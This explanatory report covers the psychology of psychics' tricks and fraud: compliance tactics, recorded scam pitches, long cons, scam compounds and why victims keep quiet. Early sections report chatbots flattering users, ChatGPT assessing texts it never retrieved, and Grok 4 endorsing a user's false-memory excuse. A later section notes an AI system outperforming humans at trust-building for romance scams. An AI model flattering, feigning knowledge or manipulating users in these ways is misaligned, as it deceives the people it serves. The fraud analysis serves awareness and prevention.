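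The web developer Baldur Bjarnason revived the comparison for modern chatbots. In a note in May, Bjarnason (2023) suggested that their training optimises for the Barnum effect, since companies have people rate a chatbot's answers and reward it for those that feel accurate. That July he made the full argument in an essay, which *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links* summarises. He argued that every reply is a statistically plausible guess, which the user's mind makes look coherent. He also argued that enthusiasts select themselves, as a psychic's audience does, and that warnings about "hallucinations" excuse wrong answers in advance. He thought the industry had discovered the trick by accident and fooled itself. The following year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended the essay as a fantastic analysis in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*

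Bjarnason's argument has failed as an account of what AI systems can do. They now write working software and have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Barnum statements work by flattering people, so they can't explain proofs in which a computer checked every step. The reasoning was already weak in 2023, because a plausible guess based on what someone has said may also be a good one, as a doctor's diagnosis often is. *A psychic's con* (2025), a blog post about the essay, objects that Bjarnason's framing primes readers to be sceptical and closes off some lines of enquiry.

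The argument better explains why people trust chatbots on subjects where they can't check the answer, such as their own character. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people play an investment game and then read made-up predictions about their future investing. Participants rated the validity of favourable predictions supposedly made by AI at about 5.1 out of 7, and astrological ones 0.66 points lower. They rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever the source, much as flattery raises the ratings of Barnum sketches. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones.

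Bjarnason's suspicion about training also has some support. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring the traits that human ratings encourage, notes that OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too much. A chatbot can also appear to have read something it hasn't. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a case from around early 2025 in which ChatGPT confidently assessed a writer's texts without having retrieved them.

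A chatbot can also recover from a miss much as a psychic does. *DelusionEval* (2026), a collection of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, includes an exchange in which a user told Grok 4 that a "car memory" had not happened and wondered whether it had been an implanted vision. Grok 4 agreed at once and explained what the vision was for. The user had supplied the excuse, as a well-prepared sitter does for a psychic. The researchers' software picked this exchange as a high-scoring example, so we can't infer from it how often such things happen.

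Chatbots can also make real inferences about their users, and researchers have measured this, but a real inference is hard to tell from a lucky guess. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) includes the diary of an intern who came home exhausted late one Friday and chatted with a companion called Day. Day said the intern sounded tired and, when asked, pointed to the shorter replies. The intern was touched that it "just... knows". The replies were in fact shorter, so this may have been a real inference. But a psychic would have made the same guess, because most people who get home late after work and a night out are tired.

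When a chatbot saves notes about a user, its readings can include an element of hot reading. In 2024, people were asking ChatGPT to tell them something about themselves that they might not know. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, tried it and was told that he had a rare blend of efficiency and creativity. When he compared this with the few notes that ChatGPT had saved about him, which mostly listed his software projects, the illusion "instantly fell apart". This comparison is harder when users can't see which facts an answer draws on. Hughes, in a post on the forum LessWrong, found that a chatbot sometimes recalled things about her and sometimes guessed, and could not reliably tell her which it was doing.

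## Which persuasion tactics do salespeople and fraudsters use, and do they work?

A psychic can succeed by seeming to know a client, but a salesperson or fraudster also has to get the client to agree to something, usually a payment. To do this, they use tactics based on compliance principles, which are common tendencies that lead people to say yes, such as obeying officials. In experiments, these tactics usually make people somewhat more likely to agree, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes to the success of real frauds.

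### Two lists of reasons why people say yes

The best-known list of persuasion tactics comes from Robert Cialdini, an American psychologist who trained alongside car dealers, fundraisers and telephone sellers to learn their methods. In *Influence* (1984), he proposed six principles. People return favours (reciprocity), act in line with what they have said or done (commitment), copy what others do (social proof), agree with people they like (liking), defer to experts and officials (authority), and want things more when there are few of them (scarcity). He later added unity, the pull of belonging to the same group.

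Stajano and Wilson based their list on the scams in *The Real Hustle*. The seven principles in their 2011 version are distraction, social compliance, herd, dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time. Three of these closely match Cialdini's.

| What people tend to do | Cialdini | Stajano and Wilson | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey officials and experts | Authority | Social compliance | A fake policeman orders a car buyer to stay in his seat, then drives off with the car |
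| Copy other people | Social proof | Herd | Accomplices pretend to win at a street card game |
| Hurry when a chance may disappear | Scarcity | Time | "This offer is only good for today" |
| Return favours | Reciprocity | | A seller offers to give up some commission |
| Stick to what they have said | Commitment | | A seller asks "Don't you want to leave something to your grandchildren?" before naming a price |
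| Agree with people they like | Liking | | A woman befriends a barman before pretending to lose a ring in his pub |
| Trust their own group | Unity | | A fraudster joins a church and sells to its members |
| Attend only to what they want | | Distraction | A job applicant fills in a form so carefully that she never suspects the agency |
| Hide their own wrongdoing | | Dishonesty | A victim thinks he is cheating someone else, so he can't easily go to the police |
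| Help people in trouble | | Kindness | A caller says that a grandson is in jail |
| Take risks for something they badly want | | Need and greed | A young band leaves its instruments with fake talent scouts |

Cialdini's list better explains why someone agrees to a request. It includes favours and early commitments, which the hustlers' list leaves out. Stajano and Wilson also cover what people fail to notice and why they may keep quiet afterwards, which helps explain scams whose victims don't knowingly agree to anything unusual. For example, people who put their cards into the programme's fake cash machine saw an error message and walked on to the next machine.

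Stajano and Wilson also borrow an idea from conjurors, who talk of being "one ahead" of the audience. In three-card monte, an operator moves three face-down cards around and players bet on which is the queen. When a stranger joins, the other players are accomplices. If he bets on the right card, one of them makes a bigger bet and the operator takes that instead. Many people think they can win because they know the sleight of hand, but someone who understands it perfectly may still lose because he wrongly believes the game is real.

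### What fraudsters say on the phone

The NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) is the most detailed study of real pitches. At the time, NASD oversaw American stockbrokers. The study used recordings from 12 law-enforcement agencies. When an agency found an older victim whom fraudsters called often, it took over the victim's phone line, and investigators answered in the victim's place.

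From about 650 tapes, the researchers chose 128 full-length transcripts covering seven kinds of scam, including investments, lotteries, rare coins and travel. They marked each use of an influence tactic and counted 1,103, or 8.6 per transcript. Investment pitches contained the most.

| Tactic | Uses |
|---|---|
| Dangling the prospect of wealth ("phantom fixation") | 248 |
| Making the offer seem rare | 168 |
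| Claiming to be from a known, legitimate business | 121 |
| Comparing the price with a higher one | 102 |
| Acting as the target's friend | 99 |
| Holding the target to an earlier commitment | 63 |
| Suggesting that everyone is buying | 59 |
| Doing a small favour | 56 |
| Steering the conversation so that every answer leads to a sale ("landscaping") | 53 |
| Asking many questions to find what moves the target | 52 |
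| Frightening the target | 42 |
| Playing an authority figure | 25 |
| Playing a young, helpless person | 15 |

The average counts repeated uses of the same tactic, since callers promised wealth nearly twice per call on average. A typical caller may therefore have used fewer than eight different tactics. The most common tactic is not on Cialdini's list, though it fits Stajano and Wilson's "need and greed".

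The researchers concluded that fraudsters fit their pitches to the victim's psychological profile. A lottery pitch might play on a widow's sense that life had treated her badly, while an investment pitch would address a self-reliant man who knew about finance. This is good evidence that callers knew what sort of person tends to fall for each scam, but weaker evidence that they assessed the individual on the line, because a lottery and an investment would need different pitches anyway. The 52 bouts of questioning suggest that callers also assessed individuals to some extent.

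### One pitch, line by line

A living trust is a legal arrangement that can pass property to heirs without probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. In 1998, a salesman for a company called United Seniors Alliance tried to sell one to the wife of a Wisconsin police chief, and an undercover tape recorded his pitch. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Death Planning Made Difficult* (2000), the record of a hearing on such sales, lists 13 false statements he made, including the following:

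| What he claimed | What it does | What a customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| AARP certified and backed the company | Borrows the good name of an organisation the customer trusts | Ring AARP on a number found independently |
| Anyone with a home or more than $10,000 needs probate | Creates a worry that the product will remove | Ask a lawyer who isn't selling the product |
| Lawyers charge for later changes, but his company didn't | Makes the price look low beside a worse offer | Get a quote from a lawyer |
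| The company wasn't "for profit" like a lawyer's office | Hides what the seller stands to gain | Ask what he earns if you sign |
| AARP's certification required a 90-day money-back guarantee | Makes signing seem free of risk | Find the guarantee in the contract |
| Signing today would save $100 | Adds a deadline to what looks like a favour | Ask for the price in writing and decide another day |

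An honest seller could also offer a discount, a guarantee or a comparison with a competitor, so customers can't recognise fraud by the type of pitch. They have to check whether the claims are true. Wisconsin convicted the salesman and two others.

The trust could also lead to a much larger sale. Walter Kulinski, another United Seniors customer, was in his eighties. According to his daughter-in-law, the company offered to prepare his tax return for free, which gave it access to all his financial records. It soon moved more than $280,000 of his investments into a 30-year annuity, an insurance contract he couldn't draw on for ten years without a substantial penalty.

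### Does a common tactic have to be an effective one?

Fraudsters may often use a tactic that makes nobody comply, because they copy one another's scripts and some of what they say is ordinary sales talk. The tapes don't show which pitches would have succeeded with real targets, because investigators were answering the phone. Norris and colleagues, who systematically reviewed fraud research, complain that it explains little about exactly how fraudsters influence decisions.

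The same tactics are common in honest selling. The NASD study found them in legitimate sales pitches, and *Marketing of medicines in primary care* found all seven of Cialdini's principles in 68 advertisements and mailings that drug companies aimed at family doctors. One promised "838 additional hugs from grandfather" if doctors protected their patients with the company's product. Conversely, *A Multilingual Behavioral Speech Dataset for Vishing and Social Engineering Detection*, which presents scripted calls for training fraud detectors, warns that real fraud calls can be indirect and low-pressure.

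A firm making thousands of calls can see which scripts sell, which gives some support to the usual argument that fraudsters would drop any tactic that didn't make money. But the firm can't easily tell why a script sells. For example, DeLiema (2017), in *Tricks Fraudsters Use to Fool the Elderly*, notes that a company told its sellers to give up on people who say "Let me think about it". DeLiema takes this as a sign that waiting protects people. It may, but many people say this as a polite refusal and were never going to buy.

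Kieffer and Mottola (2016), in *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud*, report that 30% of Americans aged 40 and over found an investment that had "made hundreds of people extremely wealthy" appealing. People who found more such lines appealing were somewhat more likely to have been victims of investment fraud, even after allowing for how often fraudsters had approached them. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 8% higher odds. Shadel and Pak (2007), in *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*, also found that victims were worse than other people at identifying fraudsters' pitch lines. These surveys suggest that the lines matter, but they don't show which ones persuaded victims.

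### What experiments have found

Experimenters can test a tactic by making the same request with and without it and counting how many people agree. The classic experiments tested three ways of ordering requests. With the foot-in-the-door technique, the requester asks for something small first. With door-in-the-face, the requester asks for something so large that people refuse, then makes the smaller request they intended all along. With low-balling, the requester gets an agreement and only then reveals less favorable terms.

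| Tactic | Request | Agreed without the tactic | Agreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door (1966) | Put a large road-safety sign in the front garden | 17% | 76% |
| Door-in-the-face (1975) | Take young offenders to the zoo | 17% | 50% |
| Low-balling (1978) | Take part in an experiment at 7 a.m. | 31% | 56% |

Later research found much smaller effects. Meta-analyses put the average correlation between compliance and either foot-in-the-door or door-in-the-face at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 could mean that 57.5% of people agree instead of 42.5%. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the foot-in-the-door experiments in 1983, nearly half had found no effect or the opposite effect. Door-in-the-face has held up better. A German team repeated the zoo experiment and reported similar results in 2021.

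Most of these experiments tested requests for small favours or help with a good cause, so it is unclear how well the tactics would work when a stranger wants someone's savings. But even a small effect can be profitable if the tactic costs nothing. A fraudster who makes 10,000 calls and raises the success rate from 1% to 1.2% gains 20 more victims.

The evidence on scarcity also points to a modest effect. In a 1975 experiment that Kieffer and Mottola describe, people rated cookies from a jar of two as more attractive than cookies from a jar of ten. The software firm Qubit analysed 6,700 tests on shopping websites in 2017 and found that low-stock messages raised revenue per visitor by 2.9% on average, and countdown timers by 1.5%. Shoppers can ignore a timer on a screen more easily than a salesman in their living room, so these figures may understate the effect of scarcity tactics in person.

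The evidence on social proof is less consistent. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone before them had given it. When Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer tried this with British students in 1980, only one answer in 396 followed the group. But in a Swiss replication published in 2023, people went along with the group about a third of the time, much as they had in Asch's experiments. How far people conform seems to depend on who they are and what they think is going on.

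In one experiment, time pressure made people worse at telling frauds from genuine offers. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, asked 170 people in China to judge whether online scenarios were genuine or fraudulent. Half had no time limit. The others had about as long for each scenario as the first group had taken on average, which is fairly mild pressure. The time limit accounted for 4.5% of the variation in people's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone from the unhurried group would do better than someone from the hurried group about 62% of the time.

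Hurrying people made a significant difference only for frauds that threatened them with a loss. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an offer of easy money is such a strong sign of fraud that people notice it even in a rush. However, their measure combines missed frauds with false alarms, so hurrying may have made some participants more suspicious of genuine messages, which wouldn't help a fraudster. The participants also risked no money and had nobody urging them on.

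Strong emotion may work differently, by making people want to pay even when they don't believe the story. Fraudsters call the excited or frightened state they aim for "the ether". DeLiema describes a Stanford experiment in which older people who were excited or angry became more interested in buying falsely advertised goods, even when they didn't find the advertisement credible. This may help explain people like the woman who kept sending money to "Donnie" while half knowing that he didn't exist.

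Experiments also confirm that how often a tactic is used is a poor guide to how well it works. Playing an authority figure was one of the rarest tactics on the NASD tapes, but *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* cites a study in which people were more susceptible to fraudulent emails that seemed to come from an authority than to those that relied on liking or social proof. Another study it cites found that younger people were more susceptible to authority and scarcity, and older people to liking and reciprocity. If so, no tactic works best on everyone, and knowing just a target's age could help a fraudster choose a better one.

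### How one company trained its sellers

The Alliance for Mature Americans sold living trusts and annuities in California in the 1990s. In 1996 the state accused the company of using deception to sell more than $200 million worth of them to 10,000 older people. *Tricks of the trade* (DeLiema, Yon and Wilber, 2016) analysed a transcript of the company's two-day training seminar and found that the trainers spent much of their effort persuading the sellers themselves. The trainers stressed the company's legitimacy, made unethical practices seem normal, and taught that selling a trust by any means was a favour to the client because it saved the family from probate. They also taught sellers to change the subject when clients asked about the price or the small print.

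George Hoffman, a former Alliance salesman, described the same training to the Senate committee. He was ready to believe it because his mother's modest estate had recently spent 22 months in probate. Even if a company has a lot to hide, sellers who believe their pitch have less to conceal from customers.

His fellow recruits included a rock musician, an unemployed used-car salesman, two housewives and a man who had sold kitchen cabinets. After a half-hour talk from a lawyer, they became "Certified Trust Advisors", with a certificate and a photo badge. Trainers told them that older people respond better to emotion than to facts, and that a seller who knew too much about the law would struggle to convey emotion. This supports the idea that ordinary people with a good script can do what supposedly gifted manipulators do.

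The script also covered how to learn about each customer. Sellers filled in what the company called a "smoke sheet" by asking about the customer's home, children and children's jobs. Customers would have taken these for normal questions about an estate. According to Hoffman, the real purpose was to find out whether they had money, and whether a friend or relative was a lawyer or investment adviser. The company then sent another agent to deliver the trust and sell an annuity, with a target of $40,000 per visit. Within a few minutes the seller had learned what the customer owned and who might warn them, without revealing that the trust was mainly a way to sell something else.

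Hoffman estimated that Alliance earned about $20 million in commissions on annuities in just over three years, and only $1 million from trusts. Its owners paid a $1.5 million fine and closed it without admitting wrongdoing. ElderLawAnswers' *Web Site Combats Annuity Sales Abuses* (2003) describes a separate case in which an insurer whose annuities Alliance sold lost $2.5 million because of the scheme.

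Other companies' manuals gave similar advice. InvestmentNews' *'Probe and disturb' viewed as key to one firm's tactics* (2007) reports that an insurance marketing firm in Colorado told its sellers to ask older people questions until they revealed their financial fears. Swanson (2007), then Minnesota's attorney general, quoted to the Senate a manual that warned agents never to ask "What do you think?" when closing a sale. This evidence shows which tactics companies believed would work, but not whether they did.

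### How lawful sellers treat uninformed customers

Researchers can study lawful sellers more directly by sending them trained customers with a prepared story. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) did this with life insurance agents in India. The agents could sell term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, or whole life insurance, which combines cover with saving. Whole life insurance earned them much more, but a customer could get more than six times as much value by buying term insurance and putting the rest of the money in a savings account. In 60 trial visits by customers who needed term insurance, agents recommended it 9% of the time.

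The researchers then randomly varied what the customers needed and what they said they wanted. Agents responded as much to customers' mistaken beliefs as to their real needs, even when correcting the mistake would have earned the agent a higher commission, presumably because contradicting a customer can lose the sale. Agents also gave worse advice to customers who seemed to know less. Much as a fraudster would, these agents used their picture of the customer to decide what they could sell, though they did not necessarily lie. In the version published in 2017, Anagol and colleagues again reported that agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products and went along with customers' false beliefs.

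Audits elsewhere have also found poor advice, though they are harder to interpret. In an American study that Anagol and colleagues describe, financial advisers tended to go along with clients' biases instead of correcting them. A European study of 1,200 visits to advisers in 27 countries classified almost 60% of the advice as unsuitable. But it counted any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky, and many economists would consider those sensible investments.

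In India, making insurance agents disclose their commission on one type of policy mostly led them to recommend another type, which paid a higher commission that they didn't have to disclose. Agents gave better advice when a customer said they had already spoken to a competitor.

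## How is a long con built, and how is the victim kept quiet afterwards?

The Alliance for Mature Americans used one visit to learn what a customer owned and another to sell an annuity. A long con is a fraud that works in a similar way, in several stages over days or months, whereas a short con takes whatever the target is carrying. The operators of a long con build trust, learn what the target has and how the target reacts, and supply evidence for a false story before they take a large sum. Many victims stay quiet afterwards because they are ashamed or don't believe it was fraud, and fraudsters often try to keep them quiet.

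### The stages of the big con

The classic account is *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940), by a linguist who studied criminals' slang. It draws on conversations with American confidence men to list ten stages that their largest frauds had in common. These frauds took place in a "big store", a fake betting club or stockbroker's office where the staff and other customers were all accomplices. A "roper" befriended the target and brought him to an "insideman", who ran the swindle.

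*Anatomy Of A Con* describes a fake stock exchange that Lou Blonger's gang ran in Denver in the 1920s. It follows Maurer's stages closely.

| Maurer's stage | What the gang learned | What the target believed |
|---|---|---|
| Find and investigate a target | He has money and knows nobody in town | A fellow tourist is making conversation |
| Gain his confidence | More about his finances, while they see the sights together | He has made a friend |
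| Steer him to the insideman | How he reacts to a lost wallet full of financial papers | They found the wallet by chance |
| Show him a dishonest way to make money | Whether he will go along with a secret tip | A successful trader is doing them a favour |
| Let him make a profit | How he behaves when he wins | The scheme works, because he collected the winnings himself |
| Decide how much he will invest | Roughly what he can raise, perhaps $20,000 | A bigger trade has already won, and he need only prove he could have covered a loss |
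| Send him home for the money | Whether he can raise it without telling anyone | He will show the money, not spend it |
| Take it | Nothing more that they need | His friend bought shares instead of selling them, and lost everything |
| Get him out of the way | Where he is, since they tell him where to go | He can win it back in another city |
| Forestall the law | Whether he has complained | The police are helping him |

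The target risked none of his own money in the early trades. The insideman first turned $10 into $20, then gave the target and the roper $500 each, which they turned into $1,000. By then the target had placed an order, seen the price move and collected the cash. This would be good evidence in a real exchange, but the gang controlled the clerk, the price board and the telephone.

The gang also encouraged the target to think he was the shrewd one. The roper deliberately kept making blunders, and the insideman took the target aside, remarked that the roper wasn't too bright, and asked the target to share the roper's hotel room and keep an eye on him. This arrangement let the roper watch the target. It also meant that when the money vanished, the target could blame the roper instead of the insideman.

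### Does the victim have to be dishonest?

Maurer thought that confidence men prospered only because their victims were dishonest, and quoted the trade's maxim that "you can't cheat an honest man". The insideman's story always involved cheating someone, such as a bookmaker or a rich employer. But Maurer learned about the victims largely from the men who had robbed them, and those men had a motive to believe that their victims deserved it.

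J. Frank Norfleet, a Texas rancher, is a counterexample. Gizmodo's *How to Spot a Sucker from 50 Paces*, an extract from Amy Reading's history of the case, describes how a gang chose him in Dallas in 1919. They wanted a self-made man, travelling alone, who could raise up to $50,000 within days but wasn't rich enough to leave such decisions to bankers. One member posed as a mule buyer and praised a carload of mules that turned out to be Norfleet's. Another, posing as a land agent, slipped a wallet into Norfleet's hotel chair and asked what they should do with it.

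Norfleet said they should return the wallet. The owner, who was the insideman, offered him a $100 reward, and Norfleet refused it. He still lost his money, because the con only required him to return the wallet and stay to hear the owner's story. An honest man is more likely than a thief to return a wallet. The gang had predicted Norfleet's honesty and used it, so good character protects a target only if the fraudster hasn't planned for it.

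### How scam compounds divide the work

Modern scam compounds run long cons by text message. In romance-baiting, operators build an online friendship or romance and then steer the victim to a fake investment, which can look legal. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 more senior people, such as managers and money launderers. The researchers call the fraud's three stages hook, line and sinker.

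In the hook stage, operators send huge numbers of opening messages, often pretending to have the wrong number. One survivor said the first few conversations had to establish the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The target would take these for normal questions from someone getting to know them. After those conversations, the team decided whether to continue.

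Operators move promising targets to encrypted apps, away from the safeguards on social media and dating sites. Another survivor described persuading targets to delete their dating apps by saying that both of them were serious about the relationship. The real reason was that the operators' accounts on those apps would soon change.

In the line stage, the operator messages the target frequently for weeks or months, sharing the target's interests and gradually mentioning a talent for investing. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The people running the compound chose that industry before they knew which men they would be talking to, because most men wouldn't ask for details and she would seem not to need their money.

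One victim told the researchers about refusing to invest because it seemed risky. The fraudster praised the victim's caution and apologised for causing discomfort. Later he asked for help managing his own account and said the victim could decide how much to invest. He then began to describe their future together in the same city. As in Denver, the fraudster put a wary target in charge of something, which probably made the danger seem smaller.

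In the sinker stage, senior staff take over and bring victims onto a fake investment platform. Victims see early profits and can often withdraw some real money, which serves the same purpose as the small wins in Denver. The staff then press them to invest much more before they miss their chance. The big store has become much cheaper to set up. Blonger's gang needed rooms, a clerk and a crowd of extras, but one survivor had heard that a copy of an investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

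Most of this work doesn't require unusual talent. Workers could copy and paste scripted dialogue, and the compounds trained them to handle objections and give targets "emotional value". One survivor's training also covered the Enneagram, a popular scheme that sorts people into nine personality types. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the hook and line work. The other 13% handled the sinker stage, strategy, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues' summary applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from that one division. There is better evidence that the work is split between workers, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

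Insiders said that compounds saved their most skilled people for the sinker stage, which demands improvisation and close attention to the victim's emotions. If so, scripts are enough to win a victim's trust, but taking their savings still requires some talent. But most interviewees were low-level workers who handed victims over before that stage, so they may have known their bosses' skill mainly by reputation. The trust-building stages need so little human talent that an AI system outdid people with six hours of training in the researchers' own experiment.

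### What victims lose besides money

In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Goffman (1952) argued that the size of a victim's loss doesn't fully explain his anger. The typical victim of a big con had thought himself too shrewd to be conned. People usually protect such beliefs with excuses, such as never having had a fair chance. The victim gave up those excuses by staking his money on what seemed a sure thing, so when he lost the money, he also lost his view of himself as shrewd.

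After the loss, one of the gang sometimes stayed behind to console the victim, which they called cooling the mark out. The "cooler" helped him accept a less flattering view of himself that he could live with, perhaps as a man who had learnt an expensive lesson, so that he would go home without complaining. Goffman then listed ways of cooling people out that he saw throughout ordinary life.

| Method | Goffman's example | Why it might work |
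|---|---|---|
| Choose the right person to do it | A senior manager or a close friend | Rank carries weight, and a friend knows which excuse will suit |
| Offer a lesser role | A rejected lover becomes a friend | The person still has something to be |
| Offer a second chance | A failed officer candidate can try again | The failure seems less final |
| Let them rage | A manager listens to the whole complaint | Anger often fades once someone has expressed it |
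| Stall | Someone suggests that the loss may not have happened | The person gets used to the idea before they are sure |
| Let them save face | An employer lets someone resign instead of firing them | Nobody else has to know |
| Compensate them | A retiring worker gets a comfortable pension | They can say they are happy to go |

Some people refuse to be cooled out. Norfleet, for example, hunted down the gang himself. Others may break down, complain to the authorities, stay on but stop making an effort, or try to rebuild elsewhere what they have lost.

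Goffman applied the argument to restaurants, shops, employers, courtship and even dying. He described psychotherapists as society's coolers, whose job is to send people back in a condition where they cause no more trouble. He noted that a gang can run away from an angry victim, while a shop or an employer has to stay and pacify people.

The comparison is unfair to many of the people it covers. Goffman concentrates on those who claimed a status and proved unfit for it, much as the victim of a con claimed to be shrewd and was fooled. An employee who loses a job because the firm is in trouble, or because the new boss wants to hire a friend, hasn't failed at anything. Comparing such employees to a man who tried to profit from a fixed race invites readers to look down on them. Goffman recognises losses that don't reflect badly on anyone, such as retirement in old age, but he says much less about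 them. He also offers illustrations rather than interviews or figures, so the article can't show how common any of this is.

There is some evidence that people go through something similar when nobody has conned them. In *The Continuing Value of Erving Goffman*, Thomas recalls that he doubted Goffman's article about con men could help him understand mothers of children with Down's syndrome, but then made it the framework of his study. *Cooling the Mother Out*, which came from that study, found that mothers interpreted the diagnosis as a loss and built an acceptance of their new situation. It also argued that Goffman had neglected gender, time and how public a loss is. But accepting a child's diagnosis is very different from accepting a theft, because a consoled fraud victim may give up a justified complaint, which is what the fraudster wants.

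### Keeping victims calm after they pay

Some fraudsters start placating victims before the victims know they have lost anything. American prosecutors call this lulling. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lulling Letters, Telegrams and Telephone Calls*, a message sent after victims pay can give them a false sense of security, delay their questions or complaints, or make the deal look less suspicious.

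The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sampson* (1962). According to the indictment, a national company took advance fees from businessmen by falsely promising to help them get loans or sell their businesses. It taught its salesmen that customers "would jump and act like puppets" if handled correctly. After collecting the fee, it wrote to say that it had accepted the customer's application, which implied that work would follow and gave the customer a reason to wait. It sent some basic financial data to lenders, mainly so that it could tell customers it had done so, and pretended to investigate complaints. Its letters also told customers that they couldn't cancel or get a refund, which gave them reason to think that complaining was useless.

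The company already had the money when it mailed the letters, so it was unclear whether it had used the mail "for the purpose of executing" the fraud, as the law required. The Court ruled that a jury could find that it had, because the letters were part of the plan from the start. The Court did not decide whether the accusations were true. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the letters only calmed people from whom the company expected no more money.

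A fraudster who is still looking for new victims can benefit when existing ones stay quiet, because a worried victim could warn the others. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Heriff* (1978), a promoter collected $45,000 for a project called Funland but spent little of it on the project. He wrote to investors promising great profits while he was still in town recruiting others, including some of their friends.

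Blonger's gang used stalling to get the victim away from the Denver police. The insideman promised to help him win his money back in San Francisco. Telegrams sent him on from there to Chicago, then to New York, and finally home to wait.

Other gangs frightened their victims into leaving. In one fraud Maurer describes, the victim bet on a fixed boxing match, and a fighter fell, spurting blood. A fake doctor pronounced the fighter dead, and everyone fled before the police could charge them. *The Big Con* (2023), a blog post about Maurer's book, says con men used chicken blood for such scenes, and that the victim was too afraid of a murder charge to worry about his savings.

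When a victim of romance baiting tries to withdraw money, the operators stall by claiming that a fee is due, the account is frozen or the system has an error, and they make the victim pay to resolve it. Suppose the screen shows a balance of $200,000 and the operator asks for $10,000 to release it. A victim who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the balance is real would expect to get back $20,000 on average, so paying can seem sensible even to someone who already suspects fraud. After the payment, the operator can invent another fee.

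### Selling victims their own money back

In a recovery fraud, someone offers to get a victim's money back in return for an upfront payment or personal information. *Defrauded and re-frauded* (2025), a guide from a Canadian association for retired federal employees, describes four common disguises. Fraudsters may claim to be from the police or a government agency, or from a firm that specialises in recovering money. They may also pose as a bank or consumer agency that apologises for the fraud and offers a refund, or as a lawyer's representative who says the victim must pay to join a class action.

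These offers resemble two of Goffman's methods, a second chance and compensation, but the victim pays for them and gets nothing. Fraudsters keep and trade records of victims, so a fraudster who calls may know how much the victim lost and to whom. Because the victim has told few people about the loss, they may take this knowledge as proof that the caller is official.

### Shame, denial and active management

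Maurer reports that con men and police agreed that about 90% of big-con victims never complained. Neither group could count the victims who didn't come forward, but the figure is plausible, given how few victims in the FTC's cases had complained.

Ashamed victims know they have been defrauded but hide it, sometimes only from certain people. Simon told the police but not most of his family. Many of the victims Maurer describes also had a practical reason to keep quiet, because reporting the fraud meant admitting that they had tried to cheat someone.

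Victims in denial have good evidence of the fraud but don't accept it. The victim of a well-run big store wasn't in denial, because the con left him thinking he had made an unlucky trade and gave him little reason to think otherwise.

Active management is what the fraudster does to keep the victim quiet, such as sending reassuring letters, inventing fees or staging a death. It can also create the other causes of silence, for example by making the victim feel like an accomplice. But it may not always be necessary. *Con artist terminology* (2021) quotes the writer Maria Konnikova's view that victims become so invested in a con that "we do most of the persuasion ourselves", and that they usually keep themselves quiet afterwards too.

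It is unclear how much of the silence each cause explains. Researchers could in principle test this by asking victims privately whether they think they were defrauded, then asking again after the fraudster's messages have stopped. Ashamed victims would say yes both times, those in denial would say no both times, and those who had only believed the fraudster's reassurances would tend to switch from no to yes.

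Some victims go on believing the fraudster even when police tell them the truth. Singapore considered this serious enough to let its police temporarily block these victims' bank accounts. It is hard to say how common this is elsewhere, though Maurer noted that big-con victims were often reluctant and untruthful witnesses even after they had lost their money.

Victims sometimes have good reason to disbelieve the police. The officer is a stranger with bad news, while the fraudster may have been kind to them for months and let them withdraw some money. Fraudsters also impersonate police, so it is reasonable to doubt a caller who claims to be an officer. In Denver, even a real officer might have been working for the gang. If a victim came back to complain, crooked policemen escorted him around the city and tried to confuse him while the gang's manager got the guilty men off the streets.

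## Who loses money to fraud, and why?

Fraud victims differ from other people in several small ways, but no known characteristic reliably predicts who will become a victim. Victims are hard to study because most researchers find them by asking people whether they have lost money to fraud, and those who have often don't say so.

### Being approached, responding and paying

Before anyone loses money to a stranger's fraud, the fraudster has to approach them, they have to respond, and they have to pay. Researchers who measure different steps can reach different conclusions about who is vulnerable. Someone who shops online every day may come across more fake shops than other people without being any worse at recognising them.

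Being approached is too common to reveal much about a person. DeLiema (2018) cites a survey in which more than 80% of American adults had received a potentially fraudulent offer. Fewer people respond, and fewer still lose anything. *We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) surveyed 6,609 volunteers, recruited through a BBC website, about ten common frauds. In the previous three years, 42% had responded to at least one and 22% had lost something of value.

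The volunteers also answered questions about ten traits that might make people easier to persuade, such as poor self-control and a tendency to follow others. Most of these traits were associated with finding a fraudulent offer believable, but the traits and believability together explained only about 7% of the variation in who responded. After accounting for the other traits, believability and whether people had responded, only a taste for unusual products was still significantly associated with losing money. Once someone replies, the outcome may therefore depend more on the fraudster than on the victim's personality.

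### Why surveys miss victims

Shadel and Pak surveyed people they already knew had lost money to fraud. When asked a simple question, only 10 to 20% of investment-fraud victims admitted it, depending on the wording, as did 14 to 56% of lottery-fraud victims. In a second survey, 62% of investment-fraud victims acknowledged it when asked a series of increasingly specific questions.

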